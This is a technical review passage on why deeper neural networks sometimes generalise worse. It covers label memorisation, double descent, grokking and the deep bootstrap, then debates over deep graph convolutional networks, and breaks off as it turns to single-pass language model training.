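Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard networks without changing any settings. Because the labels were unrelated to the images, the networks could learn nothing that would hold for new images. They still fitted almost all the labels, and training took at most a few times longer than with the true labels. The table compares runs on random and true labels, all without regularisation. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, used here in small versions.

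| Network | Weights | True labels: train / test accuracy | Random labels: train / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% / 50.5% | 99.3% / 10.6% |

A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, even though the training set had more than a million photographs and 1,000 classes. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

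A training error of zero therefore does not show how well a network will generalise. The result also counts against the explanation that large networks generalise because training confines them to a simple family of functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper, points out that networks confined to such a family could not have fitted random labels, so their training error would have been high.

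The 14-point gap of the Inception network on true labels is not clear evidence of overfitting either. If fitting the last few training images had done serious harm, the network should have scored higher on the test set earlier in training, but Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10. The network may still have fitted some noise, but fitting it late in training did little harm. On ImageNet, the test accuracy of a network with only a penalty on its weights reached 72.6% and then fell to 67.2%. Further training did make that network worse, but the drop of 5.4 points is much smaller than the final gap of 23 points.

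Of the two fully connected networks, the one with three hidden layers had half a million more weights than the one with a single hidden layer, and fitted random labels slightly better. Its test accuracy on true labels was also higher, by 1.9 points. The deeper network's greater ability to memorise noise did not make it generalise worse, though the difference in accuracy is small and may partly be chance.

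### Equal training loss from different starting points

In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) deliberately produced networks with the same layers, training images and training loss but different test errors. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with some labels swapped at random, then for 80 epochs with the correct labels. From each run they picked the saved network whose training loss was closest to 0.006.

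All the chosen networks had zero training error, but test error was higher when the researchers had swapped more labels in the first stage. Larger random starting weights also increased it. Capacity and noise in the final training set were the same in every run, so neither can explain these differences. Overfitting to the earlier labels or a poor starting point for the second stage could explain them, much as in the dispute over unsupervised pretraining.

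Guan (2024) constructed more extreme cases by hand in *How Can Deep Neural Networks Fail Even With Global Optima*. In a task with two classes, labelled 1 and −1, the network's output has a narrow spike at each training point and is zero almost everywhere else. Its training loss is exactly zero, but its output for nearly all new inputs is midway between the two labels. For 10,000 training points on a two-dimensional grid, the network needs only 402 units in its first hidden layer and two in its second.

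Extra layers can pass this output on unchanged, so equally useless networks exist at any greater depth. Kaiming He and colleagues had used the same kind of copying to show that a deep network can match a good shallow one. Guan's proof does not show that gradient descent would find the useless networks.

### Planting wrong labels to measure noise-fitting

A more direct test for memorised noise is to add known noise to the training set. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The researchers concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise noise later.

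Another of their experiments supports this conclusion. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real images, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, as we would expect if some examples fit common patterns better than others. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were about as large as chance would produce.

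Arpit and colleagues plotted accuracy on the whole training set, which mixes correct and random labels. An engineer who keeps a record of the wrong labels can measure noise-fitting separately:

1. Choose 10% of the training images and give each a wrong label, drawn at random from the other classes.
2. Train the deep and the shallow network on this same altered set.
3. After each epoch, measure how many of the planted wrong labels each network reproduces, along with its accuracy on the unaltered training images and on a clean test set.

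With ten classes, a network that is 90% accurate and has memorised none of the planted labels would reproduce about 1.1% of them, assuming its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. A network that has memorised them all would reproduce 100%. If the deep network reproduces more planted labels as its test error rises, fitting noise is the likely cause of the rise. If the share reproduced stays near 1%, the cause is probably something else.

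In *RATT*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) turned a similar measurement into an upper limit on test error. They added unlabelled images to the training set, each with a random label. With two classes, about half of these labels are wrong, and reproducing a wrong label means misclassifying the image. Training pushes the network towards these wrong labels, so it should misclassify those images at least as often as new ones. The share of wrong labels that it reproduces is therefore an upper limit on its test error, apart from sampling error.

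Nobody needs to know which of the random labels are wrong, because the limit depends only on the training error on the clean images, $e_{\text{clean}}$, and on the randomly labelled ones, $e_{\text{random}}$:

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;e_{\text{clean}}+1-2e_{\text{random}}+\text{sampling term}.$$

Suppose a network gets 2% of its clean training labels wrong and 45% of its random ones. The first three terms give a limit of 12%. With 40,000 clean and 10,000 random labels, the sampling term adds about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

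Garg and colleagues proved this for a procedure that finds the lowest possible training error, and proved similar results for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, but they needed an extra assumption for deep networks. The limit is also of little use once a network has fitted all the random labels, because it then rises to 100% even though the network may still classify new images fairly well. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, their networks fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily as more labels were randomised instead of jumping to the level of guessing.

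Planted labels also can't detect every kind of poor generalisation. In the experiment by Nichani and colleagues on handwritten zeros and ones, deeper models did worse even though the labels contained no noise. Planted labels can also lower test accuracy, so engineers should plant them in a separate diagnostic run.

### Rising test loss at constant test error

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. With two classes, it depends on the margin $m$, the network's score for the right class minus its score for the wrong one:

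$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}).$$

A positive margin means the network classified the example correctly. Suppose 95 of 100 test examples have a margin of 2 and the other five have a margin of −2. Multiplying all the network's scores by 3 or 5 doesn't change any of its answers, but it does change the loss.

| Scores multiplied by | Loss on each correct example | Loss on each misclassified example | Mean test loss | Test error |
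|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.23 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 6.002 | 0.30 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 0.50 | 5% |

Between the first two rows, the mean test loss dips to about 0.20 when the multiplier is 1.5. A plot of test loss would therefore fall and then rise, as textbooks describe for overfitting, even though the network makes the same five mistakes throughout. If every training example has a margin of 2, training loss meanwhile falls from 0.127 to 0.00005, and the gap between training and test loss grows from 0.10 to 0.50.

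Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, explained why training has this effect. They studied linear classifiers that can separate the training classes perfectly. For these, larger weights always lower the training loss further, so gradient descent never stops increasing them. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

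where $\hat w$ separates the classes with the widest possible margin and $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The direction of the weights slowly approaches that of $\hat w$, which often improves accuracy on new data. But if $\hat w$ misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to $\log t$.

They saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, apart from a brief rise. Stopping at epoch 50 because of the loss would have left accuracy 3.5 points lower. Soudry and colleagues recommend using validation error, not loss, to decide when to stop. Their proof covers deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer, so the experiment is the better evidence.

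Salman and Liu (2019), in *Overfitting Mechanism and Avoidance in Deep Neural Networks*, suggest plotting validation loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified examples. In their experiment on digits from postal envelopes, the loss rose on misclassified digits and fell on correctly classified ones. In a similar run on MNIST, validation loss rose while accuracy stayed almost constant. They call this process overfitting, which is reasonable if performance is measured by loss, but the network had hardly got worse if it is measured by accuracy.

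A rising loss still matters to anyone who uses the probabilities. In the last row of the table, the network gives each of its five wrong answers a probability of 99.995%. One remedy is to divide all the scores by a single number chosen on validation data. Dividing by 3.4 would bring the mean loss back to 0.20 and confirm that large scores had caused the rise.

Depth can make the scores grow faster. Liao and colleagues explain that multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number in a network with rectifiers and no biases after the first layer. If the weights in every layer grow by 5%, the scores grow by 16% in a 3-layer network but more than quadruple in a 30-layer one. The deeper network's test loss may therefore start rising sooner even if both networks make the same mistakes. Batch normalisation largely removes this effect because it rescales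 each layer's outputs.

Liao and colleagues removed the effect by dividing each layer's weights by their overall size before measuring the loss. Test loss then increased almost exactly linearly with training loss, even across networks whose original losses had shown no clear relationship. Each experiment compared only networks with the same architecture, so the results do not show that this adjusted loss can rank a deep network against a shallow one.

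### Test error that rises and then falls again

Larger scores can't explain a rise in test error, but such a rise may be temporary. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found temporary rises in very long training runs in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained 18-layer residual networks of many widths for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the training images mislabelled.

The narrowest networks never fitted the training set, and their test error kept falling. In networks of medium width, which could barely fit it, test error fell and then rose. In the widest networks, test error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the final test error was lower than its first minimum.

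To explain these results, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error near zero (in practice, 10% or less). Effective complexity increases with width and training time. They proposed that test error peaks when effective complexity is about equal to the number of training examples. At that point the network can barely fit the training set, and forcing it to fit the wrong labels badly distorts its other predictions. At higher effective complexity, many functions fit the training set, and gradient descent can find one that fits the wrong labels with less distortion. They presented this last step as an intuition, and noted that theory supports it for linear models.

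*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) offers a different explanation, in which two U-shaped curves overlap. Suppose one part of a network learns useful patterns by epoch 10 and then starts fitting noise, while another part learns nothing useful until epoch 100. The total test error would fall, rise and fall again. On this account, the second fall doesn't require the network to have more weights than training examples. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) cites this work as showing that using different learning rates for different layers can reduce the effect. If so, the temporary rise partly results from the optimiser's settings, even though it looks like overfitting.

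Wrong labels strongly affect whether epoch-wise double descent appears. Nakkiran and colleagues found it when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, but they list no cases without added label noise, in either image classification or translation. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found it only in convolutional networks above a certain width.

Neither of these papers varied depth in its experiments on training time. If extra layers make a training set harder to fit, the idea of effective complexity implies that a deeper network will reach its peak later. After a fixed number of epochs, the shallow network might then be past its peak while the deep one is still near its own. The deep network would appear to be overfitting when it only needed more training. This inference is untested, but training both networks well past the point where they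 fit the training set would check it.

When test error first starts to rise, its curve can't show whether the error will fall again. Training error helps somewhat, because the peak usually comes when training error is close to zero. It is safest to save the weights at the first minimum, continue at least one run of each network for much longer, and compare the saved weights with the later ones on validation data. The second minimum is not always lower. In the examples in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, stopping at the lowest test error was critical for performance.

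Two papers from 2025 play down the importance of double descent, mainly the version in which test error changes with model size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that double descent depends on measuring complexity by the number of weights, and should not appear with ordinary precautions such as early stopping. Nakkiran and colleagues had already said that early stopping often removes the effect, though they found an exception in residual networks on CIFAR-100. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reproduces the pattern in a linear model and argues that it is not special to deep learning. Even if both papers are right, the first rise in test error is not a reliable sign that more training will hurt.

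### Grokking

In the most extreme cases, a network fits its training set perfectly while doing no better than guessing on held-out examples, then much later learns to classify them all correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found this in networks trained on small, artificial tasks with an exact rule. A typical example is modular addition, which wraps round like hours on a clock, so that 11 + 3 = 2. The network trains on some of the possible sums and must work out the rest. With smaller training sets, the networks needed more training before they generalised.

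Before the improvement, the accuracy curves look like those of the chaotic networks that Xiao and colleagues studied, so the curves alone can't show which networks will eventually generalise.

*Omnigrok* (2022) reproduced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required a slightly unusual set-up. The paper attributes grokking to a mismatch between the training and test losses. In this account, a network with large weights can fit the training set without generalising, and its test accuracy improves only after further training has shrunk the weights.

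The amount of training data also affects grokking. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) notes that the delay Power and colleagues found is most marked when there is barely enough data for perfect generalisation, and that test loss typically does not fall steadily. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) links grokking to double descent. In its experiments on modular addition, smaller training sets made double descent across model sizes more likely.

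For a small task with an exact rule, it is therefore worth continuing to train long after the network has fitted the training set. There is much less evidence that this helps with photographs and ordinary text, so waiting for grokking would be a poor default there. A late improvement may also not last. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of how researchers measure grokking, cites work on "anti-grokking", a late collapse in generalisation.

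### Training the same network on repeated and fresh data

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran and colleagues proposed comparing a network's test error not with its training error but with the test error of the same network trained on fresh data. If $f_t$ has taken $t$ training steps on a fixed, repeated training set, and $f_t^{\text{fresh}}$ has taken the same number with new examples at every step, then

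$$\text{test}(f_t)=\text{test}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})+\big[\text{test}(f_t)-\text{test}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})\big].$$

The first term measures how well the network learns in $t$ steps from an unlimited supply of examples. The second, called the bootstrap error, measures how much worse it does when it reuses a limited set instead.

The comparison required far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so the researchers used a generative model to produce six million similar ones and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They trained one copy of each network for 100 epochs on 50,000 images and the other for one pass over five million. They stopped both copies when the first one's training error reached 1%, if it did. They mostly measured soft error, which is 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

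They did this for 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks of different widths and depths, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million weights. The final soft errors of the two copies were often within 3% of each other, even though one copy was trained on a hundred times as many different images. So in these experiments, a network's test error depended mostly on how quickly it learned from fresh data.

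In an invented example, a shallow and a deep network train on the same repeated images, and both reach a training error of 1%. The shallow network has a test error of 9% and the deep one 12%, so they differ only in the gap between training and test error. When both take the same number of steps on fresh images instead, their test errors are 8.5% and 11%, so the deep network is still 2.5 points worse.

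$$\underbrace{12-9}_{\text{difference in test error}}=\underbrace{(11-8.5)}_{\text{fresh data}}+\underbrace{(1-0.5)}_{\text{cost of reuse}}$$

Of the three-point difference, 2.5 points appear even when neither network sees an image twice, so overfitting a small training set can explain only the remaining half-point. The 2.5 points could come from slow optimisation or limited capacity. Continuing both runs on fresh data would help separate these causes.

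The experiments also bear on Erhan and colleagues' question about pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, starting from either an early stage or the end of its pretraining. The fully pretrained version generalised better from the small set and also learned faster from fresh images. The same pretraining can therefore look like a regulariser when training images are limited and an aid to optimisation when they are always new.

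Nakkiran and colleagues write that some networks generalise better "because" (their quotation marks) they learn faster from fresh data. Fast learning and good generalisation could both result from a design that suits images. The comparison can still show that a deep network's disadvantage doesn't depend on reusing data, even if it doesn't explain why the network learns slowly.

The researchers found a larger bootstrap error with small training sets and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and they warn that it can also be large during epoch-wise double descent. Test loss differed sharply between the two copies even when soft error was similar, because the network that trained on repeated images kept increasing its scores. Once that network has fitted its training set, it almost stops changing while the other continues to improve, so a comparison after that point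 exaggerates the harm from reusing images.

Few engineers have a hundred times more data than they normally train on. Nakkiran and colleagues had only 155,000 ImageNet photographs for a task of telling hunting dogs from birds. They compared 120 epochs on 10,000 of the photographs with the same number of steps on the full set, which took fewer than eight passes. They used random crops and flips so that repeated photographs were never quite the same. An engineer with a large dataset can do the same by training the deep and shallow networks on a small part of it and, separately, on all of it for the same number of steps.

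## 2018 to 2026: graph neural networks, where similar curves led to different diagnoses

Studies of the same few small graphs have variously attributed the worse performance of deeper graph neural networks to overfitting, optimisation failure and a problem peculiar to graphs called over-smoothing. Overfitting is an obvious explanation because researchers often have only 20 labelled examples per class to train on.

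A graph is a set of items, called nodes, joined by links. In Cora, a standard benchmark, the nodes are 2,708 research papers and the links are 5,429 citations. Each paper has a list of 1,433 numbers that describe its text, and the task is to sort the papers into seven subjects. The network usually trains on the labels of 140 papers and is tested on another 1,000. PubMed, a larger citation graph, has 19,717 papers in three classes but only 60 training labels.

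A graph convolutional network (GCN) combines each paper's numbers with those of the papers it is linked to. If row $i$ of $X^{(l)}$ describes node $i$ at layer $l$, the next layer computes

$$X^{(l+1)}=\rho\big(\hat A\,X^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\big).$$

The propagation step multiplies by $\hat A$, which replaces each node's numbers with a weighted sum of its own numbers and its neighbours'. For two linked nodes with $d_i$ and $d_j$ links, the weight is $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$. The transformation step multiplies by the trained weights $W$ and applies the non-linear function $\rho$, usually a rectifier.

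Each extra layer lets a prediction draw on papers one citation further away, which ought to help. But accuracy often peaks at two or three layers. Peng, Lei and Wei (2024), in *Beyond Over-smoothing*, list these test accuracies for an ordinary GCN:

| Layers | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.1% | 69.5% | 64.9% | 60.3% | 28.7% |
| PubMed | 79.0% | 61.2% | 40.9% | 22.4% | 35.3% |

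Random guessing would score about 14% on Cora and 33% on PubMed.

### What over-smoothing predicts

In 2018, Qimai Li, Zhichao Han and Xiao-Ming Wu pointed out that repeated propagation makes the nodes' representations more and more alike. Suppose a graph has three papers, where the outer two have the values 1 and −1 and are each linked only to the middle one, which has the value 0. The first step of propagation turns the outer values into ½ and −½ and leaves the middle one at 0, and every further step halves the outer values again. After ten steps, the difference between the outer papers is about a thousandth of what it was.

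In a larger connected graph, repeated propagation makes each node's values proportional to $\sqrt{d_i+1}$, an effect called over-smoothing. The network can then tell papers apart only by their number of links.

Cong, Ramezani and Mahdavi (2021) point out in *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks* that over-smoothing should lower training accuracy as well as test accuracy, because a classifier can't give different labels to nearly identical inputs. Optimisation failure would also lower both, whereas overfitting would leave training accuracy high.

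Over-smoothing can also act in two different ways. Simplified graph convolution (SGC) propagates the inputs $k$ times and then applies a single weight matrix, giving $\hat A^kXW$. Training can't change the smoothing, so the smoothing limits what the model can represent in practice. A GCN has trained weights between its propagation steps and may learn to restore the differences between nodes that smoothing reduces. In that case, over-smoothing gives the network a bad starting point, which is an optimisation problem.

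In *Revisiting Oversmoothing in Deep GCNs*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) observed this recovery in a 32-layer GCN on a graph of 34 nodes. Before training, the layers made the nodes almost indistinguishable, but this similarity gradually disappeared over 500 epochs. Cong and colleagues found a similar effect on Cora, where the part of the representation that held information beyond a node's number of links shrank with depth in untrained GCNs but grew with depth in trained ones.

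Smoothing on real citation graphs may also be slow. Cong and colleagues give 0.9964 as the second-largest eigenvalue of Cora's propagation matrix. The most persistent difference between nodes therefore loses less than 4% of its size over ten steps, and takes about 190 steps to halve. Other differences fade faster, so the eigenvalue doesn't measure how much useful information survives. Still, it is a reason to doubt that smoothing alone explains a sharp fall in performance within eight layers.

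### Deep networks that fitted their training labels

Yang and colleagues trained networks of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 50 layers on Cora for 1,000 epochs. Training and test loss both fell in the shallow networks, but in the deeper ones training loss dropped almost to zero while test loss fell and then rose. Yang and colleagues concluded that overfitting might be the main cause of the deeper networks' lower accuracy. But they also noted that test accuracy stayed stable as test loss rose, which happens when a network's scores grow while its mistakes stay the same.

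Their accuracy figures are better evidence. The 32-layer network had a higher training accuracy than the two-layer network (98.7% against 95.3%) but a lower test accuracy (74.0% against 81.2%), so its gap between training and test accuracy was 10.6 points larger. Optimisation failure can't easily explain that pattern, and neither can over-smoothing severe enough to make nodes indistinguishable.

They also varied how much weight each node gave to its neighbours, and the results are further evidence against over-smoothing as the explanation. With that weight at zero, the network did not use the citations, so no smoothing could occur, yet test accuracy still fell from 50.8% with two layers to 39.9% with 32. In the 32-layer network, giving neighbours 20 times the usual weight raised test accuracy slightly, from 74.0% to 75.5%.

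The team considered shortcuts necessary to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding, so they used them in every network with more than three hidden layers. This largely removed one possible cause of optimisation failure before they started measuring.

Cong and colleagues trained GCNs of up to ten layers to high training accuracy on Cora without shortcut connections. They switched off dropout and the penalty on the weights, both of which can lower training accuracy. The deeper networks needed more iterations to fit the training labels and did worse on held-out nodes.

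To explain the poor generalisation, they derived a limit on how far a prediction can change when one training node swaps places with a test node. After $T$ steps of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ on $m$ training nodes, the limit is

$$\epsilon=\frac{2\eta\,CG}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\eta S)^{t-1}.$$

$C$ limits how fast the network's output can change, $G$ how large the gradient can be, and $S$ how fast the gradient can change. A larger $\epsilon$ allows a larger gap between training and test error. $\epsilon$ grows with the number of steps, and $C$, $G$ and $S$ can all grow exponentially with depth. A deep GCN can therefore have a larger $\epsilon$ both because it has more layers and because it needs more steps.

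This is only an upper limit, so the actual gap could be much smaller. Cong and colleagues did find some support for the theory in artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, where the measured gaps of four kinds of network followed the predicted order.

In their account, slow optimisation and overfitting are parts of the same process. An engineer who stops training a deep GCN early sees low training accuracy, which suggests optimisation failure. With more training, training accuracy rises but test accuracy lags behind, which suggests overfitting.

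### Separating propagation depth from transformation depth

*Evaluating Deep Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) plotted training and test accuracy for GCNs on PubMed, and both fell sharply with depth. Because training accuracy fell too, the paper ruled out overfitting as the main cause, as Kaiming He's group had done for image classifiers on the same grounds.

An ordinary GCN layer performs one propagation and one transformation, so adding layers increases both. Zhang and colleagues varied the two numbers separately:

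- They doubled the propagation steps in every layer. Test accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary GCN with between one and eight layers, although the representations were smoother.
- They kept two transformations and added only propagation steps. Test accuracy fell slightly, without the sharp drop of an ordinary GCN.
- They removed propagation, which left an ordinary fully connected network. Test accuracy dropped quickly between three and seven layers, but stayed stable when they added shortcuts.

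Most of the harm therefore came from stacking transformations. Shortcuts also made the decline much smaller in a full GCN. Zhang and colleagues call the cause "model degradation", but this term only names the fall in accuracy without explaining it. They argued against vanishing gradients as the cause because, on Cora, the first layer's gradient was at least as large in a seven-layer GCN as in a two-layer one.

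They also found that the best number of propagation steps depends on how many labels are available. With 20 labels per class on Cora, SGC's test accuracy fell from 81.5% at two steps to 78.8% at 20. With one label per class, it rose from 53.8% at two steps to 66.7% at 16. When labels are very scarce, the benefit of using information from more distant papers evidently outweighs the harm from some smoothing.

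Peng and colleagues separated the two depths in a different way. They applied $K$ propagation steps and then multiplied by $L$ extra weight matrices:

$$Z=\big(\hat A^KXW\big)\,W^{(1)}W^{(2)}\cdots W^{(L)}.$$

With no extra matrices or only two, test accuracy on Cora stayed high until $K$ passed about 120. With about eight extra matrices, it dropped significantly. The researchers concluded that deep GCNs do worse mainly because their stacked transformations are hard to train.

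The formula supports Peng and colleagues more strongly than they point out. It has no non-linear function between the extra matrices, so they multiply out to a single matrix. As long as no layer is narrower than the number of classes, the deep version can represent exactly the same functions as the shallow one. Too little or too much capacity therefore can't explain the drop, which must come from how training behaves. But Peng and colleagues tabulate only test accuracy, so we can't tell whether training failed to fit the labels or found a fit that generalised badly.

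They also tested GCNII, a network that mixes the original inputs back in at every layer and keeps each layer's transformation close to the identity. Its test accuracy on Cora rose from 82.2% with two layers to 85.5% with 64. Applying GCNII's changes only to propagation had a limited benefit, while applying them only to transformation helped much more.

One result fits less well with Peng and colleagues' view that over-smoothing is a side issue. In their figures for 32-layer GCNs on PubMed, DropEdge, which removes random links during training, raised test accuracy from 22.4% to 77.0%. They say DropEdge acts on over-smoothing. If it works by reducing over-smoothing, then over-smoothing was a major problem in that network. Cong and colleagues describe DropEdge as a way of narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy, but that alone could hardly explain such a gain in a network that had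 failed to fit its training labels.

### Which differences in set-up matter

The table compares the main depth experiments in the four studies.

| Study | Basic deep network | Training and regularisation | Training accuracy when deep | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Up to 50 layers, with shortcuts | 1,000 epochs; otherwise the original GCN settings | High | Overfitting |
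| Cong and colleagues | Up to 10 layers, no shortcuts | More iterations for deeper networks; no dropout or weight penalty | High | Slow training, then poor generalisation |
| Zhang and colleagues | No shortcuts | Not stated for the depth tests | Low | Model degradation |
| Peng and colleagues | Up to 64 layers, no shortcuts | Not stated | Not tabulated | Poor trainability |

Shortcuts could explain much of the disagreement between Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, because the deep networks that fitted the training data well had shortcuts and those that fitted it badly didn't. Both teams used the standard 20 labels per class, so the number of labels can't explain the disagreement.

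Cong and colleagues reached high training accuracy without shortcuts, so longer training and the absence of regularisation are more likely explanations for it. A penalty on the weights changes the function being minimised. If the penalty is strong, a deep network may fit its labels badly even when the optimiser has worked perfectly. The low training accuracy on PubMed would be better evidence of optimisation failure if Zhang and colleagues had repeated the runs for longer and without regularisation.

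So each team may be right about whether overfitting is the main problem in the networks it trained. Their claims conflict only as general statements about deep GCNs. Two other disagreements are harder to reconcile.

Results differ on how much accuracy falls when depth adds propagation steps but no extra transformations. Yang and colleagues report that SGC's training and test accuracy fall rapidly with depth on Cora and PubMed, but the other two teams that tested it found only small drops in accuracy over the first 10 or 20 steps. Training settings may explain the disagreement. Propagation shrinks the differences between nodes, so the classifier needs larger weights to separate them, and a short run or a strong penalty on the weights could keep those weights too small.

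Results also differ for GCNs with shortcuts. Peng and colleagues found that a 64-layer GCN with shortcuts had wildly fluctuating gradients and poor accuracy, whereas Yang and colleagues trained a 50-layer one to almost zero training loss. The shortcuts may have been placed differently, and signals can grow quickly in a residual network without normalisation. Comparing these results therefore requires more detail than whether a network has shortcuts.

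### Signals that shrink to zero

*The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that researchers had sometimes mistaken shrinking signals for over-smoothing. Park, Choi and colleagues measured the differences between nodes in 128-layer networks, removing one operation at a time. The differences shrank slowly with propagation alone, but with transformation and rectifiers and no propagation, they shrank almost as fast as in the full network. The nodes had become alike because all their values were approaching zero.

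The usual starting weights help explain this. Many graph-network programs use Glorot and Bengio's scale, which suits activation functions that are roughly linear near zero. A rectifier sets negative values to zero, so with this scale, each layer halves the signal's mean squared value when the layers are wide and equal in width. Ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth, even without links between nodes. Doubling the variance of the starting weights prevents this shrinkage in an ordinary network.

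Park and colleagues also gave every node identical inputs, so that the network began completely over-smoothed. A trained GCN could still separate the nodes, because propagation depends on how many links each node has. With shortcuts and batch normalisation, the team trained graph networks of up to 1,024 layers and reported that the added depth did not reduce performance. This is good evidence that poor signal flow, an optimisation problem, had limited the performance of many earlier deep GCNs.

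Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, agree that vanishing gradients are central but give propagation a larger role. For a layer without a non-linear function, they show that the squared factors by which it stretches or shrinks a gradient are

$$\lambda_i^2\,\mu_j,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the propagation matrix and the $\mu_j$ are those of $WW^\top$. No $\lambda_i$ is larger than 1 in size, so propagation can only shrink gradients further. In the three-paper graph, the eigenvalues are 1, ½ and −⅙. Propagation leaves one part of the gradient unchanged, halves another at every layer and cuts the third to a sixth.

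Park and colleagues call the effect of propagation marginal, while Arroyo and colleagues hold that propagation makes gradients vanish faster than in ordinary networks. They measured different things, since Park's team tracked differences between nodes in the forward pass and Arroyo's team analysed gradients before training. Neither result fits easily with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that gradients had not vanished at seven layers. However, a network that has not yet fitted its labels can keep a large gradient because its errors are large.

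*Backward Oversmoothing* (2025) presents over-smoothing as a cause of optimisation failure. Gradients pass back through the same propagation steps as the forward signals, so they are smoothed too. According to its analysis, the non-linear function makes forward and backward smoothing interact, and the backward signal becomes over-smoothed in the middle layers.

Extra propagation can still do harm. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) studied a mathematical model of graphs with noisy inputs and found that greater depth was essential for better performance, but that over-smoothing could appear if the architecture, including the strength of its shortcuts, was not well tuned.

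### An experiment to separate the diagnoses

The studies that varied propagation and transformation separately reported test accuracy for those experiments, but not the matching training accuracy. A single experiment on Cora could supply it:

1. Build four networks, with either 2 or 16 propagation steps and either 2 or 16 transformations. Keep the layer widths equal and use no shortcuts, dropout or penalty on the weights.
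2. Train each from Glorot and Bengio's starting weights and from weights with twice the variance. Tune the learning rate separately for each network, and continue until they all reach the same low training loss or a generous time limit.
3. Record training and test accuracy over several random seeds. Then repeat the runs with more labels. After setting aside the usual 500 validation and 1,000 test papers, Cora has 1,208 left for training, compared with the usual 140.

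The diagnoses predict different results in the two networks that are deep in only one respect.

| Diagnosis | 16 propagations, 2 transformations | 2 propagations, 16 transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Over-smoothing | Low training accuracy | Little change from the shallow network |
| Optimisation failure in the transformations | Little change from the shallow network | Low training accuracy, which better starting weights raise |
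| Overfitting by the transformations | Little change from the shallow network | High training accuracy but low test accuracy, with a smaller gap when there are more labels |

Limited capacity probably doesn't explain low training accuracy in the right-hand column, because the 14 added transformations could copy their input. If training accuracy stays low from both sets of starting weights, adding shortcuts would be a sensible next test. If only the network with 16 propagation steps and 16 transformations trains badly, propagation and transformation must be interacting, as *Backward Oversmoothing* proposes.

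## 2020 to 2026: language models and reinforcement learning, where the usual two curves are missing

The graph studies could compare training accuracy with test accuracy, but researchers who train large language models often have only one informative curve. In reinforcement learning, neither curve has its usual meaning.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss on a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Perplexity, another common score, is $e$ raised to the average loss.

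### Why one pass leaves one curve

In single-pass training, the program measures the loss on each new batch of text before using that batch to change the weights. The weights $\theta_t$ therefore depend on earlier batches but not on the current one, $B_t$. If every batch is a random sample from the same source, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_{B_t}(\theta_t)\,\big|\,\theta_t\big]=E(f_{\theta_t}),$$

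where the right-hand side is the expected loss on new text. The training curve is already a held-out curve, apart from sampling noise. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, rely on this when they use training loss in place of validation loss for 30 language models.

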